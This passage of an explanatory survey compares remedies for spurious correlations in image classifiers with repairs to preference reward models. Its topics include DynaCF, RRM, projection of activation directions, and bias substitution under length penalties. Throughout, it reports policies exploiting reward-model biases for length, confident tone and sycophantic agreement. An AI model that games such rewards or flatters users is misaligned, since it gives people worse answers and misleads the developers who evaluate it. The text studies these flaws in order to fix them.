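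*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) does without most of the group labels that group DRO needs. It trains a first model briefly, so that the model learns the shortcut but does not memorise the exceptions. It then trains a second model on data that repeat many times the training examples the first model got wrong. Across two image tasks and two text tasks, this raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over standard training, closing 75% of the gap to group DRO. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The method still needs group labels on a small validation set, to decide how long to train the first model and how often to repeat its errors.

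Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reweight preference pairs in the opposite direction. Written rules edit the chosen response's formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases and leave its main content alone. During training, the reward model scores the original and the edited versions. Its sensitivity s to a pair is the average change in the score gap, plus a penalty for each edited version that drops below the rejected response. The pair then gets the weight

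w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If removing the formatting shrinks a lead from 0.8 points to 0.5, s is 0.3 and the weight is 0.7. If removing it eliminates a two-point lead, the weight is 0.1.

Just Train Twice gives more weight to training examples where the shortcut fails, while DynaCF gives less weight to examples where the model seems to be using a shortcut. Reducing weight is probably safer for preference data. A misclassified picture in Waterbirds is usually a real exception to the shortcut, but a misranked preference pair may only reflect a rater's mistake, and giving it more weight would teach the reward model that mistake.

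The table gives DynaCF's results on RM-Bench. The last column uses the same rough calculation as for the Skywork models.

| Reward model | Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style relative to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Standard | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 0.8 |

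Reweighting reduced both models' reliance on style, but the smaller one still scored at chance on the hard comparisons. Skywork's 2025 reward models of the same two sizes scored 67.9% and 70.1% on those comparisons, so better preference data has so far helped more than reweighting.

Calculating the weights only once, before training, lowered accuracy on the hard comparisons to 38.5%, below that of standard training. A reward model that has not yet learned to use a cue can't be used to identify which pairs will encourage it to do so. DynaCF also misses any cue that its rules do not edit, and Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against the resulting reward model.

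### Changing the data

Background swapping removes the correlation between background and label from the training pictures. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) first train a small detector to separate foreground from background. For Waterbirds, 287 pictures with coarse hand-made outlines were enough to train it. A second network fills the hole each object leaves, and the classifier then trains on objects pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

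They tested several remedies on Waterbirds twice, once with the usual training set and once without any birds on mismatched backgrounds. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

| Method | With mismatched birds | Without mismatched birds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
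| Background swapping | about 93% | about 92% |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining did worse than standard training when no training example broke the correlation, which left neither method any exceptions to give weight to. Heavy augmentation, which here meant blending pictures together and randomly changing their colours, also made results worse. That weakens Gwern's argument that modern image pipelines protect against biased data, at least for backgrounds.

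The quality of the filled-in background mattered little. Using the picture's average colour instead of a generated background lowered accuracy by about two points. Accuracy fell sharply when the outline missed parts of the bird, probably because the "background" then contained pieces of another bird. Including some background in the outline did little harm.

Nobody can cut the content out of an answer in this way. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, keep each response whole and change the question it appears under. For every preference pair, they borrow the chosen and rejected responses of two other prompts, picked at random. Six responses make 15 possible pairs under the original prompt:

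- The original pair keeps its label.
- In eight pairs, only one response was written for the prompt, and that response wins.
- In six pairs, neither response was written for the prompt, and the label is a tie.

Suppose raters usually chose answers with bold text. A rule that prefers bold text predicts the original labels, but it also predicts winners in the tied pairs. It does not help in the eight mixed pairs, because each side contains equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses.

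The method raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9b-it from 80.61% to 84.15%. The researchers also trained two policies by direct preference optimisation, one on labels from the old reward model and one on labels from the new. Their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 33.46% and 52.49%, respectively.

Liu and colleagues prove that the added pairs remove the effect of artefacts visible in the responses alone, such as length, formatting and stock phrases. The proof depends on a simple causal model, but a flexible network could match all 15 labels by ranking responses by relevance first and scoring bold text higher only when both responses fit the prompt. The original pair also still reflects raters' preference for bold text.

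The method can't correct a preference for answers that agree with the user, because whether an answer agrees depends on the prompt. An answer about tax law, borrowed from another prompt, neither endorses nor disputes a user's claim about vaccines. On-topic answers agree with the user more often than borrowed ones do, and they are always the preferred answers in the extra pairs, so those pairs might even strengthen a preference for agreement.

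### Adjusting the last layer

A classifier's last layer combines the network's internal features into a score for each label. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the standard way, then replace its last layer with one fitted to a small set of examples in which every group is equally common. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% they list for group DRO. On celebrity portraits, where hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious feature, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

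A new last layer can use only what the rest of the network computes, so the network must already have represented the birds. Another experiment shows this more directly. A network trained on a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched birds had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test pictures. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of those pictures with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey.

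These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may be where they learned to recognise birds. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pictures with an easy digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the top half matched the label in every training picture, the networks ignored the bottom half, so worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new classifier fitted to their internal features could still classify the bottom half well if it showed a digit or a piece of clothing. If it showed a car or a truck, the new classifier did well only when at least 1% of the training pictures had broken the correlation. A shortcut that always matches the label and is much easier to learn than the core feature can therefore keep a network from learning the core feature properly.

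Even when a network has learned a feature, the feature may be too weak for retraining the last layer to make the network rely on it. An ImageNet network classified by shape rather than texture in 21.4% of pictures where the two conflicted. Retraining its last layer on pictures stripped of their usual texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

Fein and colleagues intervene at almost the same point in a reward model. Their probe for a property such as hedging gives a direction p in the model's internal activity, scaled to length 1. If h is the activity just before the score is computed, they replace it with

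h′ = h − (p · h) p

Where the score is a weighted sum r = w · h, as it usually is, the new score is

r′ = w · h′ = (w − (w · p) p) · h

Removing a direction from the activations is the same as changing the last layer's weights. It requires a few hundred pairs of examples that differ in only one property, and no new preference labels.

The method worked for length, whether a model had scored long answers higher or lower. In the older DeBERTa model, the rank correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067. After the hedging correction, every model scored the direct answer higher on questions it ranked correctly and the hedged answer higher on questions it got wrong. The method also reduced the effect of answer order in three of the five models. With all three corrections combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

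The strength of the correction needs tuning for each model. In one test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward model scored high confidence higher on questions it got right. Fully removing the direction raised the correlation between confidence preference and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, so the direction had carried useful information in the Llama model.

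The method did not work for sycophancy, because removing the direction for agreement could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. The preference for the style of particular language models also looks hard to separate from content.

These results partly support the fourth prediction, that reward models often represent the core feature without giving it enough weight. For padding and hedging, removing a direction made models rank more answers correctly without teaching them anything new, so the information about correctness must already have been there. The question is still open for sycophancy. A direct test would be to train a probe for correctness and apply it to the pairs that a reward model ranks wrongly because of a user's suggestion.

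*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) describes SHIFT, a different way to choose what to remove. A person inspects the sparse-autoencoder features that most affect a classifier's answers and switches off those that seem irrelevant to the task. The paper tests this on a classifier of short biographies, trained on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Switching off the features related to gender made the classifier rely much more on profession, even though SHIFT used no biographies of female professors or male nurses. Gender is an easy case, though, because it plainly should not decide someone's profession. To judge a feature for agreement or detail in a reward model, a person would have to know when agreement or detail is warranted.

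### Penalising dependence on a cue

An invariance penalty is an extra term in the loss that grows when a model's output or internal features vary with the spurious feature. CORAL, one such method for images, pushes the internal features to have the same statistics in every group. In the Waterbirds tests by Roder and Schweighofer, CORAL's worst-group accuracy was 78.4%, a little better than standard training. Without mismatched birds, it was 22.0%, worse than standard training.

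Ye and colleagues designed a penalty for reward models. They call it PRISM, but it has no connection with the preference data set of that name. A program measures each response's length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates it from 0 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy. The loss then includes the penalty

λ₂ Σ corr(r, Φ_j)²

where Φ_j is the j-th measured feature and the correlation is taken over a batch of responses. A second term demands a slightly larger score gap from pairs whose two responses have similar features. The listed cues cannot explain the choice in such pairs, so training puts more pressure on other properties.

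The resulting model scored 87.8% on RewardBench, against 83.6% for a standard model of the same size. On RM-Bench, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But it was right in 90.6% of the easy comparisons and only 46.9% of the hard ones, a gap of 43.7 points, which is about the same as for Skywork's 2024 model. Some of the gap may exist because formatting was not on the list of cues. The model could also still tend to prefer the more elaborate of two answers to the same prompt, even if the correlation across all prompts is zero.

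The list of cues is itself a source of error. GPT-4o rated creativity and helpfulness, among other qualities, but a reward model's score should rise with helpfulness.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, a reward model that doesn't need a list of shortcuts. It splits its internal activity into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. A second network is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, and training adjusts the split to make that network fail. In a test with a planted shortcut, 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones began with the same stock phrase. Accuracy on altered test pairs fell by 11.4 points for a standard reward model and by 1.7 for CausalRM.

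The reason this works is unclear. Training strips the unused part of information that predicts people's choices, which can include a stock phrase, so nothing in the objective clearly keeps such a phrase out of the score. The method also limits how much information the scoring part can hold, which may explain some of the benefit.

### Missing group labels and unknown cues

The obstacles to using the image remedies directly on preference data are as follows:

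| Image remedy | What it needs | Obstacle in preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | A group label for every training example | Labels exist only for cues that someone has named and measured |
| Just Train Twice | Group labels for validation, and errors that mark real exceptions | Many errors are raters' mistakes |
| Last-layer retraining | A small set with all groups equally common | Balancing the set requires knowing the cues |
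| Background swapping | A way to separate the core feature from the rest | Content and wording cannot be cut apart |
| Invariance penalties | Group labels or a measurement of each cue | Cues missing from the list go unpenalised |

Length is the main exception, because a program can count words. Developers could sort pairs by whether the chosen response is longer and apply group DRO. But the number of groups grows quickly with the number of cues. If each of ten cues can favour either the chosen or the rejected response, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and many will contain few pairs or none. Labelling pairs for agreement with the user also requires knowing whether the user was right.

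### When one shortcut replaces another

The fifth prediction was that removing one spurious feature would increase reliance on another, as happens in image classifiers. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues used pictures in which both the background and a nearby object were correlated with the type of car. Methods that suppressed one of these cues made the classifier rely more on the other.

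*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a similar effect in a language model. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

score = r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

They used values of 0, 4 and 8 for λ, with four random seeds each. The table compares the runs without a penalty with those under the strongest one:

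| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers to open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have called the repair a success. Without the penalty, stated confidence and accuracy on open questions did not change during training, so the damage came from the penalty rather than from reinforcement learning alone.

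The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedges because they take up words, and that reward models already give hedged answers lower scores. This fits the rise in confidence, but that rise is small compared with the 15-point loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may also reduce accuracy directly, by leaving the model less room to recall facts before it commits to an answer. Repeating the runs with an added penalty on unwarranted confidence would help separate the two explanations.

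The experiment supports the fifth prediction for a policy, in one small model. The reward model stayed the same, so the result does not show that a reward model retrained without one cue relies more on another. Not every other bias grew under the penalty. The model did not become significantly more likely to give in to users who disputed its answers. The researchers had some reason to expect that it would, because in 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In the robot-arm task, removing irrelevant features simply improved the learned reward. Bias substitution is therefore a real risk of a repair, but nobody has measured how common it is.

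### Why a fixed benchmark cannot certify a repair

A reward benchmark measures how a reward model scores a fixed set of responses, but training depends on how it scores the responses the policy writes during training.

Suppose a response has quality q, length l and confidence of tone c, each with variance 1 in the starting policy, and quality is unrelated to the other two. The original reward is q + l + c/2, and the repair removes the length term, leaving q + c/2. As in the toy model of over-optimisation, training at strength t moves each feature's average by t times its covariance with the reward.

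Two developers apply the repaired reward to different starting policies. In the first, length and confidence are unrelated. In the second, longer answers tend to sound less confident, with a covariance of −0.5:

| Starting policy | Change in confidence, original reward | Change in confidence, repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Length and confidence unrelated | +0.5t | +0.5t |
| Longer answers less confident | 0 | +0.5t |

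Removing the reward for length leaves confidence unchanged for the first developer but increases it for the second, because the length reward had been limiting the effect of the bias toward confidence. Any benchmark with fixed responses gives both developers the same result because they use the same reward model.

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a general version of this. It classifies a repair by what happens to the true reward and to the other spurious features once a policy has been trained:

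| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The proof constructs four starting policies that share the same reward model, repair and benchmark. Training the first leads to success, the second to success with a side effect, the third to bias substitution and the fourth to overcorrection. Every benchmark measurement is identical across the four cases, even if the benchmark includes the true reward of each response. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how often a good benchmark result is misleading.

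The researchers re-examined the length correction by Huang and colleagues. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, three of the four newer reward models ended with a stronger correlation than before, now in favour of short answers. In one case, using the corrected score to choose the best of several solutions to mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. The correction by Fein and colleagues did better in these tests, though the two papers share several authors.

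Yang and colleagues compared InfoRM, an earlier method meant to filter out irrelevant information, with a standard reward model on mathematics. InfoRM ranked 66.1% of the pairs correctly, close to the standard model's 67.9%, but the policy trained against InfoRM solved 48.0% of the problems, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained against the standard model.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the scores. If a repair doubles every score, all rankings stay the same, but the policy trains as if the KL penalty were half as large.

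### Testing the policy's own outputs

*Reward Bias Substitution* proposes a test that compares two policies, one optimised for the original reward and one for the repaired reward. The optimisation can be a short training run or even just picking the highest-scoring of several responses. Developers then measure the change in true quality and in every spurious feature they can name, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They should repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families, because a repair can succeed with one and fail with another.

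A second theorem states that these measurements are enough to tell the outcomes apart, which is true almost by definition because the outcomes are defined by those same changes. In practice, the measurements are hard to obtain. True quality is often hard to judge, label bias can be mistaken for improvement, and a spurious feature that nobody thought to measure can still grow unnoticed.

The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on repairing preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to establish a success in this sense. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when the researchers repeated the tests. Twelve others found that a trained policy improved, but did not track a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's quality. Many of the 30 targeted length, but none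 measured whether the trained policy had become more confident.
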